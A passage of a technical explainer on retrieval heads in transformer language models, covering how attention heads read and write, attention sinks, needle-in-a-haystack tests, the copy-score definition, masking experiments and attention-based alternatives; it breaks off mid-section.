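# Retrieval heads in transformer language models: what counts as one and how detection methods define the concept

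## How an attention head works and how retrieval is tested

A retrieval head is an attention head that fetches information from the model's input text. Attention heads are small units that run in parallel inside a transformer, the design behind most current language models, and a large model has hundreds or thousands of them. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) coined the term in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. In every model they examined, roughly one head in twenty seemed to account for most of the model's ability to repeat a fact from a long document.

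Researchers identify retrieval heads by scoring every head in a model, choosing a cut-off, and applying the name to the heads that score above it. Which heads qualify depends on what the procedure scores. Even with a fixed procedure, the count varies somewhat. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, counted from 81 to 95 retrieval heads in one model as the set of test contexts changed. Disagreements about what a retrieval head is therefore tend to be about what to measure, and the candidate measurements apply to different stages of a head's computation.

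### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The name "Ralph", for example, may be one token after a space but two ("R" and "alph") without one. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

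The attention and feed-forward parts of each layer both add their results to the token's existing vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream itself does no computation. At any depth it holds the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added, and information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

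Heads in the same layer add to the residual stream independently. The original description of the transformer joined the results of all heads and multiplied the joined vector by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying each head's result by its own slice of that matrix and summing the products gives the same answer. Each head also works in a small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to parts of the stream that barely interact. Because heads' outputs add, researchers can score heads one at a time, though this leaves open whether a single head is the right unit for describing retrieval.

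### Where a head reads and what it writes

At every position a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query vector, a key and a value. The query vector is easy to confuse with the user's question, but every position has one, whether or not anybody has asked anything. The attention weight that position *t* gives to position *j* depends on how well the query vector at *t* matches the key at *j*:

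$$\alpha_{t,j}=\frac{\exp\left(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{i\le t}\exp\left(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_h}\right)}$$

The product of query and key is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. Dividing by the square root of the head's dimension, $d_h$, keeps the products in a workable range. The rest of the formula, the softmax function, turns the scaled products into positive weights that add up to 1. The sum runs only over positions up to *t* because in these models a position can use information only from itself and earlier positions.

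The weight then scales what the head passes on. In the notation of Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, the output that a head at position *t* takes from position *j* is

$$o_{t,j}=\alpha_{t,j}\,W_O v_j$$

where $v_j$ is the value vector at *j* and $W_O$ is the head's output matrix, which carries the value back into the full residual stream. Summing over all *j* gives the head's whole output at *t*.

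Queries and keys determine where the head reads, and values and the output matrix determine what it writes. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK circuit and the OV circuit. To show that the two can be separated, they describe a thought experiment in which one runs a model, records every attention weight, and then runs it again with those weights frozen. In the second run, what each head writes is a linear function of the content at the positions it reads.

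A small made-up case shows why the separation matters. Take the two-token text "in Paris", with two heads at work on the second position. In both heads the scaled query-key products are 0 for "in" and 1.39 for "Paris". The exponentials are 1 and 4, so both heads give "in" a weight of 0.2 and "Paris" a weight of 0.8. Let the residual stream have just two dimensions, and let the heads differ in their values and output matrices:

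| | Weight on "in" | Weight on "Paris" | $W_O v$ from "in" | $W_O v$ from "Paris" | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.2 | 0.8 | (1, 1) | (5, 0) | (4.2, 0.2) |
| Head B | 0.2 | 0.8 | (1, 1) | (0, 5) | (0.2, 4.2) |

Anyone who inspected only the attention weights would take these for the same head.

After the final layer, the model multiplies the residual stream, which includes the heads' outputs, by an unembedding matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product with a token's row is that token's logit, its raw score as the next token. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose the row for "Paris" is (1, 0) and the row for "France" is (0, 1). Head A adds 4.2 to the logit of "Paris" and 0.2 to that of "France", and head B does the reverse. A gap of 4 logits multiplies the odds of one token against the other by about 55, so head A greatly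 raises the odds of repeating the word, and head B greatly raises the odds of naming the country.

Because the stream is a sum, researchers can compute this direct push for any head. Later layers also transform what the head wrote, so the direct push is only part of the head's effect. It is a better guide to the full effect for heads near the output than for heads in much earlier layers. The sum also leaves out the rescaling steps that real transformers apply between layers.

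An attention weight shows which position a head attends to, but not what information the head takes from it. By the middle of a model, the vector at a position holds more than the word there, because earlier heads have already brought in information from elsewhere. Gema and colleagues give the example of a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and writes "Yuki", the name of the person whom the text connects with the tower. In their illustration, one head gives the tower a weight of 0.30 and contributes almost nothing to the logit of "Yuki", while another gives it only 0.08 and contributes 1.3.

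### Attention sinks

An attention head's softmax weights must add up to 1, so even when no key matches the query vector well, the weight has to go somewhere. In most models, it goes to the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named such tokens "attention sinks" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. When they let Llama-2-13B attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose to 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens along with the most recent 1,020, perplexity fell to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60, which showed that the model needed tokens at the start of the text but that their content hardly mattered.

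Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that in a typical prompt almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B fell on the marker that opens the text. They argue that attention sinks like this one are useful because they stop a deep model from blending its tokens until they become indistinguishable. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, emphasize the mismatch between the attention a sink receives and the little information it carries, so high attention alone does not make a token a sink.

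*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's keys and values are much smaller than those of other tokens. The token still draws attention because its key points in nearly the same direction as the query vectors. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe. Otherwise the head defaults to the opening marker, which acts as the sink. That marker's value vector is the shortest of all, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

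Retrieval heads also seem to attend to the first token when they aren't retrieving. Wu and colleagues observed that when a model invented an answer instead of finding the one in its input, its retrieval heads were mostly attending to that token. Such attention sinks receive large weights but contribute little, so attention weights are an unreliable measure of how much information a head moves. Elhage and colleagues dealt with this by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, which reduces the sinks to roughly their real importance. The survey by Su and colleagues describes newer designs that weaken sinks by adding a gate to each attention layer, so thresholds tuned on one kind of model may not work on another.

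### Key-value groups

While a model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Wu and colleagues put the size of this cache at more than 50 gigabytes for Llama 2 7B with 100,000 tokens of input. *GQA* (2023) introduced grouped-query attention, which shrinks the cache by dividing the heads of a layer into groups that each share a single set of keys and values. A layer with 32 heads in 8 groups stores a quarter of what it otherwise would. Grouped-query attention is now standard in large language models, according to *HydraHead* (2026), although some of the older models in retrieval-head research, including Llama 2 7B, don't use it.

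Heads in a key-value group share the same keys and values, but each has its own query vectors and its own slice of the output matrix, so they can attend to different positions and write different outputs. An engineer who wants to save memory by discarding the cache of heads that do not retrieve must therefore keep a group's whole cache if even one of its heads is a retrieval head. Similarly, a researcher who wants to switch off one head cannot change its keys or values without affecting the other heads in the group. This is presumably one attraction of the method that Gema and colleagues use, which replaces the head's query vector and leaves the shared keys and values unchanged.

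### Needle tests

To score heads for retrieval, researchers need a task where they know what the model must retrieve and where it is in the text. Most use the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester hides a short statement (the needle) in a long, irrelevant text (the haystack) and asks the model a question that only the needle answers. Because the tester chose the needle's position, they can check whether a head attends to it.

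In Wu and colleagues' version, one needle recommends a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best activity San Francisco has to offer. They used three sets of question, needle and haystack, and tested each at 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, with 10 insertion depths per length, for about 600 trials per model. They also checked by hand that the model could not answer from what it had learned in training. Bayram ensures the same thing with less work by making the answer random. The needle is "The secret passphrase is" followed by five random characters, the haystack comes from old books, and the question is "What is the secret passphrase?"

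A weakness of this test is that a model can find the needle by matching words, since "secret passphrase" appears in both the question and the needle and, most likely, nowhere else in the haystack. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, usually written NoLiMa, that removes this shortcut. One of its needles says that a character named Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" The model has to connect the opera house with Dresden. On a measure of word overlap from 0 to 1, questions and needles score 0.905 in the plain test and 0.069 in NoLiMa.

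In one comparison at 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 56.2% when the question did not use the needle's own words. Small open models still do badly on this kind of task. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B falls from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B from 30.6% to 4.0%. These figures don't show how the largest current systems perform. The paper's method, which adjusts how the model encodes position based on the question, raised Qwen2.5-7B's score at 4,000 tokens to 56.5%. This suggests that a fair part of the difficulty is in directing attention to the right place, and less of it in working out the answer afterwards.

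Researchers call retrieval literal when the words of the answer appear in the relevant text, and non-literal when the model has to work them out from the meaning. In NoLiMa, Modarressi and colleagues removed the word overlap between question and needle, but the answer can still appear in the needle. In the Dresden example, the model has to infer which text is the needle, but a head could then copy the answer, "Yuki", from it. Results on NoLiMa are therefore better evidence about non-literal searching than about non-literal answering, although Gema and colleagues treat it as a test of non-literal retrieval and say that its answers may share no words with the needle.

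### Induction heads

Researchers had described the functions of individual heads before retrieval heads were identified, and the best-known example is the induction head. An induction head completes repeated patterns. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely. Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in toy transformers with two layers and no feed-forward networks. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then looked for them in larger models (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022).

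The mechanism uses two heads in different layers. The first, a previous-token head, adds information about the preceding token to each position, so the position of B now contains information about A. When A appears again, the second head's query vector matches keys that contain this information, so the head attends to B and raises B's logit. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) calls these two steps prefix matching and copying, which correspond to the reading and writing sides of a head. Elhage and colleagues found that the second head attends to the first token and does nothing if the text contains no earlier A.

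The changing definition of induction heads is relevant to retrieval heads. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier work defined induction heads vaguely. It had found a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together and named the heads in the cluster. Because analysing weights directly is much harder in large models, they switched to defining an induction head by its behaviour, as one that does prefix matching and copying on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Using random tokens rules out heads that merely copy words likely to come next in ordinary prose. The measurements still form a continuum, with a clear group of heads far above chance but no sharp border around it. Olsson and colleagues also argue that these heads complete looser patterns, in which the earlier token only resembles the present one, as when a model translates a sentence word by word. They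 acknowledge that, for large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most learning from context is correlational.

Wu and colleagues hypothesized that some heads, like induction heads, might perform a conditional copy from a relevant passage to the output. They write that both kinds of head search the input and repeat parts of it, but an induction head continues a pattern it finds, whereas a retrieval head redirects information according to the context. Bayram distinguishes them more sharply, saying that an induction head responds to local repetition of tokens, while a retrieval head copies a span from far away because a question requires it. Researchers identify induction heads by their effect on the next token and retrieval heads by their attention to a target the researchers have marked in advance.

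The distinction is clear in principle but harder to apply in a plain needle test. A model that answers the passphrase question will often begin by repeating the needle, with "The secret passphrase is". An ordinary induction head would then attend to the first characters of the code simply because they followed the same words before. The same applies to the San Francisco needle, where each word after the first few in the answer also continues a repeated sequence. A score like Wu and colleagues' copy score, which credits a head for attending to the needle token that the model is about to output, has no obvious way to exclude such heads. Bayram does not claim that the detected heads are induction heads, only that the two groups need not coincide.

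Attention and output scores describe what a head does while the model answers. To test whether the answer depends on the head, researchers ablate it, disabling it by zeroing its output, masking it or replacing its activity with an average while the rest of the model runs as usual. Any drop in performance indicates what the model loses without that head, although other heads may compensate for its absence.

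## The view that a retrieval head copies the answer

Wu and colleagues proposed the original definition, and researchers still use it widely. On this view, a retrieval head is a head that attends to a word in the needle at the moment the model repeats that word. The detector runs a needle test, lets the model write its answer one token at a time, and records where each head's attention peaks at every step. A head copies a token if it meets two conditions:

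1. The position with the head's largest attention weight lies inside the needle.
2. The token at that position is the same as the token the model is generating.

The copy score is the fraction of the needle that a head copies:

$$\text{copy score}(h)=\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here $k$ is the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies from it. Wu and colleagues call this the retrieval score, but "copy score" is clearer now that several other retrieval scores exist.

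Suppose the needle is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day", with one token per word, and the model repeats all ten words. One head might behave like this:

| Token the model generates | Where the head attends most | Copied? |
|---|---|---|
| eat | "eat" in the needle | Yes |
| a | first "a" in the needle | Yes |
| sandwich | "sandwich" in the needle | Yes |
| in | first token of the whole text | No |
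| Dolores | "Dolores" in the needle | Yes |
| Park | "Park" in the needle | Yes |
| on | "sunny" in the needle | No |
| a | first "a" in the needle | Yes |
| sunny | "sunny" in the needle | Yes |
| day | "day" in the haystack | No |

The head copies seven of the ten tokens, so its score is 0.7. It misses "in" because its attention falls back on the attention sink, "on" because it attends to the wrong word of the needle, and "day" because it attends to the right word in the wrong place. It gets the second "a" by attending to the first one, which counts because only the token has to match. (The formula treats $g_h$ as a set, which leaves the handling of repeated words open. The count here goes step by step.)

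The main argument for this definition is that a head is unlikely to score well by accident. In a context of 50,000 tokens, its attention would have to land repeatedly on the right token just before the model writes that token. A head whose attention stays on the attention sink scores zero. Even a head that always attends to the needle scores low unless its attention moves through the needle token by token as the model writes the answer.

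The score also takes little compute, since it needs only the attention weights from ordinary runs. According to the paper's public code, *Retrieval Head* (nightdessert, 2024), one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory can handle texts of up to 50,000 tokens. The definition leads to the testable prediction that a model without its high-scoring heads should no longer be able to repeat the needle.

### From scores to a head set

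Wu and colleagues ran roughly 600 needle trials on each model, using greedy decoding, and averaged each head's score over those trials. They classed a head as a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1.

An average of 0.1 could mean that a head copies the whole needle in a tenth of the trials or a tenth of the needle in all of them. To separate these cases, Wu and colleagues also measured activation frequency, the share of trials in which a head copies at least one needle token. In Llama-2-7B-80K, a version of Llama 2 7B with further training on long texts, 12 heads were active in every trial (the preprint's introduction gives 13), compared with 36 in Yi-6B-200K. Weaker heads responded only to certain phrases, such as "in Dolores park". *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) applies the two conditions one step at a time and finds that the active heads change as the model generates the answer.

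The detection results seem stable as long as the task stays the same. In the version Wu and colleagues published at ICLR 2025, the ranking of the top heads fluctuated early in the run and then settled, and raising the number of needles from 10 to 100 did not change which heads they found in Mistral 7B. The code's documentation recommends texts of up to 5,000 tokens for users in a hurry, because a few samples are enough to find the strongest heads. But all these checks use needles that the model can repeat word for word, so they can't show whether other kinds of retrieval would pick out the same heads.

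### How few heads qualify

The original study covered models with up to 34 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Yi, Mistral and Qwen1.5 families, and Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model that activates only part of its network for each token. These open models date from 2023 and early 2024 and are far weaker than current systems.

In each of them, between 45% and 73% of heads had a copy score of exactly zero. Another 25% to 52% scored between 0 and 0.1, and 3% to 6% scored above 0.1. The claim that about one head in twenty is a retrieval head comes from that 3% to 6%.

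The preprint's text sets the threshold at 0.1, but a figure caption implies a threshold of 0.5 by saying that fewer than 5% of heads score above it. In the scores published with the code, the ten best heads in Llama-2-7B-80K score 0.94, 0.92, 0.80, 0.62, 0.61, 0.56, 0.46, 0.44, 0.42 and 0.40. Six of the model's 1,024 heads (0.6%) score above 0.5, and roughly 33 score above 0.1. The ICLR version gives the share above 0.5 as 0.1% to 0.8% across all models. The "one in twenty" figure therefore describes heads that copy at least a tenth of the needle on average, while fewer than one in a hundred heads copy most of it.

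Nothing in the top ten scores suggests a natural place to draw the line, and the ICLR version justifies 0.1 only as a minimal level of activity. Later researchers have moved it:

- Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, tried 0.05 and 0.1 on each model and kept whichever gave better results in the training method they were developing. They settled on 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.05 for Qwen3-8B and two Olmo 3 models, which selected 4% to 10% of heads.
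- *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses 0.01 and attributes that figure to Wu and colleagues. Unless it is a misprint, it could admit far more heads, since up to 55% of the heads in the original study scored above zero.
- Bayram keeps 0.1 but loosens the score. A head qualifies if, at the position where the answer begins, its attention peaks inside the needle in more than a tenth of samples, whether or not it peaks on the right token. This selects 4.1% of heads in Llama 2 7B, 4.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, 7.5% in Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% in OLMo-2-7B.

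Retrieval heads are a small minority under most of these rules, and I would not read much into whether the figure is 4% or 8%. Sparsity may also depend on the task. Wu and colleagues acknowledge in the ICLR version that needle tests rely unusually heavily on retrieval, and that a model may use many more of its heads when a task requires stored knowledge and reasoning. They cite earlier work that found about 50% sparsity in general chat.

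### Whether training changes the heads

Wu and colleagues argue that retrieval heads form during a model's initial training and that later training reuses them. They compared each head's copy score in a base model with its score in a model derived from it. The correlation was 0.84 between Llama 2 7B and its long-text version, 0.87 between Qwen1.5-14B and its chat version, and 0.91 between Mistral 7B and Mixtral. Llama 2 had its retrieval heads before it was trained on long texts.

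The correlations between model families were all below 0.1. Wu and colleagues attribute this to differences in training, but the result is less informative than it looks because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. There was no reason to expect head 19 in layer 16 of one model to do the same job as the head with the same label in an unrelated model.

Newer work supports the claim about derived models. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked copy scores while they trained Hunyuan-A13B, a Tencent model with 80 billion parameters, on 200 billion tokens of mostly long documents. With the same threshold of 0.1, the number of retrieval heads rose throughout. Of the 30 highest-scoring heads, 24 stayed in the top 30 over the first 20 billion tokens, and 28 or 29 stayed there between each later pair of checkpoints.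 *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models built to compare head sizes. Continued training raised the average number of retrieval heads from 4 to 7 in one design and from 5 to 6.3 in another, and every head that qualified beforehand still qualified afterwards.

Liang and colleagues also propose the copy score as an easy way to monitor progress, because it works on a base model that can't yet follow instructions. The average score of the initial retrieval heads correlated at 0.90 with later results on RULER, a long-text benchmark, and at 0.79 on average over three benchmarks. The correlation for needle-test accuracy, which reached 100% early and stayed there, was 0.75. These correlations come from only six checkpoints of one model that was improving in most respects at once, so they are weak evidence that the heads cause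 the improvement.

Bayram studied an earlier stage, using 45 checkpoints from the initial training of OLMo-2-7B. The number of retrieval heads stayed near 100 for the first 2 trillion tokens, then rose to between 300 and 449, or up to 44% of the model's 1,024 heads. A separate run on the finished model counted only 87. Different test settings or later training may explain the difference, but at face value the checkpoint counts don't fit the idea that retrieval heads are a small, fixed set.

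### What happens without these heads

The most persuasive evidence for the definition comes from masking. Wu and colleagues masked heads in order of copy score, highest first, masked equal numbers of random heads for comparison, and tested the models on needles not used for detection. Llama-2-7B-80K scored 63.6 on the needle test with its top 20 heads masked, compared with 94.7 with 20 random heads masked. When they masked the top 50 heads, about 5% of the total, every model they tested this way scored below 50.

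The answers deteriorated gradually. Once the heads with scores above roughly 0.4 were masked, the models began to omit details, for instance recommending Dolores Park on a sunny day but not the sandwich. With more heads masked, they produced made-up answers, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that each head holds a small piece of the needle and that weaker heads can partly compensate for stronger ones. The sentences remained fluent, so masking had not caused a general loss of language ability.

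Bayram found the same contrast in newer models, using the passphrase test. Masking 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B reduced accuracy from 100% to zero, and masking 58 in Qwen2.5-7B reduced it to 58%. Masking the same number of random heads made no difference in either model.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the heads matter outside needle tests, using Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They took recent news articles, which the model could not have seen in training, and had GPT-4 write questions with answers in the text. The model's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was between 55 and 57 with no heads masked and with 50 or 100 random heads masked. Masking 50 retrieval heads lowered it to 47.5, and masking 100 lowered it to 32.3.

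They also tested chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Here the comparison with random heads is less clean:

| Accuracy with chain-of-thought | No masking | 50 retrieval heads | 50 random heads | 100 retrieval heads | 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.1% | 22.1% | 34.4% | 2.0% | 21.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 43.6% | 26.1% | 37.6% | 24.8% | 29.3% |

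Removing retrieval heads clearly hurts GSM8K performance more than removing random heads, and the errors are what we would expect from failed retrieval. In one case, the model left out the price of a pair of shoes, which the question had stated. But removing any 100 heads halves the GSM8K score, and on MMLU the difference between removing retrieval heads and removing random ones shrinks to 4.5 points.

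Masking retrieval heads changed accuracy little when the model had to answer without reasoning first. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model was then relying mainly on knowledge stored in its feed-forward layers. The MMLU results support this, since accuracy fell only from 57.0% to 54.0% with 100 retrieval heads masked. The GSM8K results can't be used to support it, because accuracy without reasoning was only about 2.5% before masking and had almost no room to fall.

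### Choices inside the definition

The copy score uses the position with the most attention and ignores how much attention that position gets. Researchers therefore don't have to choose a minimum attention weight, but the score can favor heads that contribute less to the answer. Suppose one head gives 0.31 of its attention to the sink and 0.30 to the right needle token, so it gets no credit for that step. A second head gets full credit because it gives 0.03 to the right token and less to each of thousands of other tokens. Since a head's output scales with its attention weights, the first head probably contributes about ten times as much to the answer, if the two heads have similar value vectors and output matrices.

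Requiring an exact match links the head's attention to the model's output without examining what the head writes. This shortcut is reasonable for heads that write the token they attend to. Gema and colleagues show that when such a head concentrates its attention on a single position, the copy score amounts to a binary version of their own write score. But the copy score falls to near zero when the model has to infer the answer from the needle's meaning.

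Even in plain copying, a head could attend to the right word and get no credit under an exact-match test, because many tokenizers treat "Eat" at the start of an answer and "eat" in the middle of a sentence as different tokens. The test also counts all tokens equally, so a head that copies only "a" from the ten-word needle scores the same as one that copies only "Dolores", although the model could often guess "a" from grammar.

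The score also depends on how the model answers, because the denominator is the length of the needle. If the model replies with just "eat a sandwich", no head can score above 0.3. This makes a fixed threshold harder to apply across models, especially those that reason before answering. Ma and Okazaki switched off reasoning in Qwen3-8B when they computed its scores. They suspect that reasoning text made detection less accurate in Olmo-3-7B-Think.

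### Copying or paraphrase

The ICLR version keeps the copy score but makes a broader claim about the heads it identifies. In the abstract, Wu and colleagues write that these heads retrieve information "(either copy-paste or paraphrase)", a phrase missing from both the preprint and the abstract on the conference website. The introduction similarly describes a "copy-paste or paraphrase algorithm". They say that they detect the heads by copying, but that the same heads are active when a model paraphrases, answers questions or reasons.

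The new evidence on paraphrase is two examples in the appendix, which also has two examples of question answering. In one of the paraphrase examples, the model has to reword a sentence about the Whispering Forest of Lunthera. It produces a sensible paraphrase when 100 random heads are masked, but writes about "murmurous shapes" in the "Lunthara Woods" when 100 retrieval heads are masked.

This suggests that heads found by copying also help with paraphrasing, which is unsurprising because a good paraphrase still has to copy names. It doesn't show that the copy score finds the heads that do the rest of the paraphrasing, since a head that only helped replace words with synonyms would score zero. The broader wording therefore describes more uses of copying heads but doesn't change the definition.

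In the ICLR version, Wu and colleagues also dispute that retrieval heads are just induction heads under a new name. They say that the work on induction heads studied models with fewer than a billion parameters and focused on learning from examples in the prompt, whereas they studied much larger models and factual accuracy over long texts. These are differences in what the researchers tested, so many of the heads could still be the same.

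### Finding the heads without a question

In *RazorAttention* (2024), Tang, Lin and colleagues at Huawei effectively treat that possibility as a method. They wanted to shrink the cache of keys and values by keeping distant tokens only for the heads that use them. To find those heads, they generate 2,500 random tokens, repeat the sequence four times and feed the result to the model, with no needle or question.

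They then score every head in two ways. One score picks out induction heads, and the other picks out echo heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the current token instead of the token after it. If the repeated block has $K$ tokens, the scores for a head are its average attention weights at two fixed distances:

$$E_h=\operatorname{mean}_m\,\alpha_{m,\,m-K}\qquad I_h=\operatorname{mean}_m\,\alpha_{m,\,m-K+1}$$

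*BOSCH* (2026) uses the method as a baseline and spells out these averages, but prints the second index as $m-K-1$. That index would be the token before the earlier copy, which doesn't match the paper's description of an induction head.

Tang and colleagues select the 14% of heads with the highest induction scores and the 1% with the highest echo scores, rather than using a threshold. These heads keep their full cache. The others keep the first four tokens, a window of at least 4,000 recent tokens, and a single "compensation token" that averages everything discarded. This cuts the cache by about 70% on long inputs. Average scores on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, fell only slightly, from 36.03 to 35.87 for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and from 46.15 to 45.97 for the 72-billion-parameter version.

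The choice of heads matters. On one question-answering task, the model scored 46.9% when every head had a full cache, 45.5% when only the selected heads had one, and 40.7% when random heads had one instead. Giving random heads a full cache was no better than giving none of the heads one.

The success of a question-free test casts doubt on the idea that retrieval heads respond specifically to the information needed to answer a question. Much of their ability seems to be generic copying, which can be detected with random repeated text alone. The two methods may still select different heads, and Tang and colleagues keep three to five times as many as Wu and colleagues would. They need the larger number to keep accuracy close to that of the full model, which scored 87.1% on a needle test with Qwen1.5-7B-Chat. When they protected the echo heads and the top 5% of induction heads, accuracy was 69.5%.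 It rose to 78.4% at 8%, 84.6% at 11% and 86.6% at 14%.

Echo heads pose a different problem for the copy score. Tang and colleagues found that protecting 1% of heads, chosen by echo score, greatly improved retrieval in Llama-2-7B-80K, possibly because induction heads rely on echo heads. But an echo head attends to the token the model has just written, while the copy score counts only attention to the token the model is about to write. An echo head will therefore score zero unless a word repeats, however much the model depends on it.

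In models that use key-value groups, Tang and colleagues have to protect whole groups. Bayram counts 47 retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B, scattered so that each group of four that contains any has an average of 1.5. Protecting these heads, which make up 4.6% of the total, would mean keeping about 31 of the model's 256 groups, or 12% of the cache.

### Training a model on its own copying heads

Ma and Okazaki use the copy score to improve models. Their method, RetMask, finds retrieval heads by running Wu and colleagues' code on texts of up to 5,000 tokens, then makes a second version of the model with those heads switched off. Both versions answer the same ordinary user requests, about 294,000 in the main experiment. Direct preference optimization then trains the original model to favour its own answer to each request over the second version's.

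In a typical mistake, the masked model shortened the name Chengdu Push Biotechnology to "Chengdu" and garbled the address when asked to write an introduction for the company. Masking too few heads produces no useful contrast, and masking too many produces gibberish. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the threshold of 0.1 masks 40 heads. Masking more than 60 reduced accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, to below 10%, which is further evidence that these heads do much besides searching long documents.

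On HELMET, a benchmark of long-text tasks, RetMask raised the Llama model's average at 128,000 tokens from 46.40 to 48.68. When Ma and Okazaki masked the same number of non-retrieval heads, the average rose to 47.19, so about a third of the gain did not depend on choosing retrieval heads. The rest is decent evidence that the copy score picks out something useful. The training requests averaged only 64 tokens, which fits the view that the model can already retrieve from long texts and that this ability needs only strengthening.

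The improvement was largest in tasks that require a model to refer back to its sources. The score for writing with citations rose from 3.09 to 5.25, and the score for ranking passages by relevance rose from 13.73 to 18.16. Synthetic recall, the category closest to a needle test, had little room to improve and rose only from 95.13 to 95.44. The version trained with non-retrieval heads masked scored higher on it, at 96.69. The benefits therefore appeared mostly in tasks unlike the one used to find the heads.

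Other models gained less. Qwen3-8B improved from 44.73 to 45.62 at 128,000 tokens, slightly below the 45.86 that Ma and Okazaki report for random masking in their main comparison. At 8,000 tokens, RetMask improved the same model slightly, while random masking made it worse. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct went from 43.73 to 45.51 at 8,000 tokens and from 25.00 to 25.59 at 64,000. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of less than a point could easily be noise.

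Ma and Okazaki attribute the pattern to how concentrated the copy scores are. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few heads do most of the copying, so masking them produces clearly worse answers to learn from. In Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the scores are more spread out, and the remaining heads can compensate for the masked ones. This explanation is plausible, but four models are too few to establish it. Changes inside the Llama model support the idea that training acted on the intended heads, since the copy scores of the masked heads rose by 0.051 on average and those of the others by only 0.001. Ma and Okazaki acknowledge that their detector targets copying alone and suggest that detection based on real data might find better heads to train.

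## The view that a retrieval head attends to the relevant text

A model can use a passage without repeating any of it. Under a second definition, a retrieval head gives much of its attention to the relevant text while the model answers, whether or not it attends to the word the model is about to write. The usual measure is attention mass, the sum of the head's attention weights over a span of text.

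The clearest case for this view comes from questions that take more than one step to answer. Suppose a long text gives the ages and favorite things of John and Mary, and the question asks for the younger one's favorite thing. The model has to use the ages, but its answer never mentions them, so a head that fetches the ages gets a copy score of zero. Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Heads Matter*, built needles of this kind because they thought the copy score neglected reasoning. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* keeps the copying rule for plain needle tests but argues that questions combining several facts need a definition based on where attention goes. Paraphrase raises the same problem, because the copy score does not count synonyms.

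The copying rule can miss heads even when the answer appears word for word in the text. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CompressKV*, describe a head whose attention does not peak on "sandwich" when the model writes that word, though it attends strongly to surrounding words such as "eat" and "a thing". They call heads that attend to an answer and its surroundings "semantic retrieval heads".

Both groups also had a practical motive, which was to shrink the cache of keys and values by working out which heads or tokens should get space in it. Fu and colleagues considered the copy score too sparse for this because so many heads score zero.

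### Scoring attention to the answer

Gema and colleagues write the scores from these two papers in one schematic form:

$$S_h\propto\sum_{t}\sum_{j\in R_t}w_j\,\alpha_{t,j}$$

At each step $t$ of the answer, the score is a weighted sum of the head's attention to a set of relevant positions $R_t$, where $w_j$ is the weight on position $j$. The methods differ in which positions they include and how they weight them.

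Fu and colleagues' method, HeadKV, takes the correct answer as the relevant text. If $A$ is the set of positions that the answer occupies in the input, and the answer has $n$ tokens, their score amounts to

$$S_h^{\text{HeadKV}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\;\sum_{j\in A\,\cap\,\text{Top}_n(t)}\alpha_{t,j}$$

where $\text{Top}_n(t)$ is the set of $n$ positions that the head attends to most at step $t$. A head no longer has to put its highest weight on the right token. It earns credit for any answer token among its top $n$, in proportion to the weight.

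Lin and colleagues drop the top-$n$ condition and the division by length:

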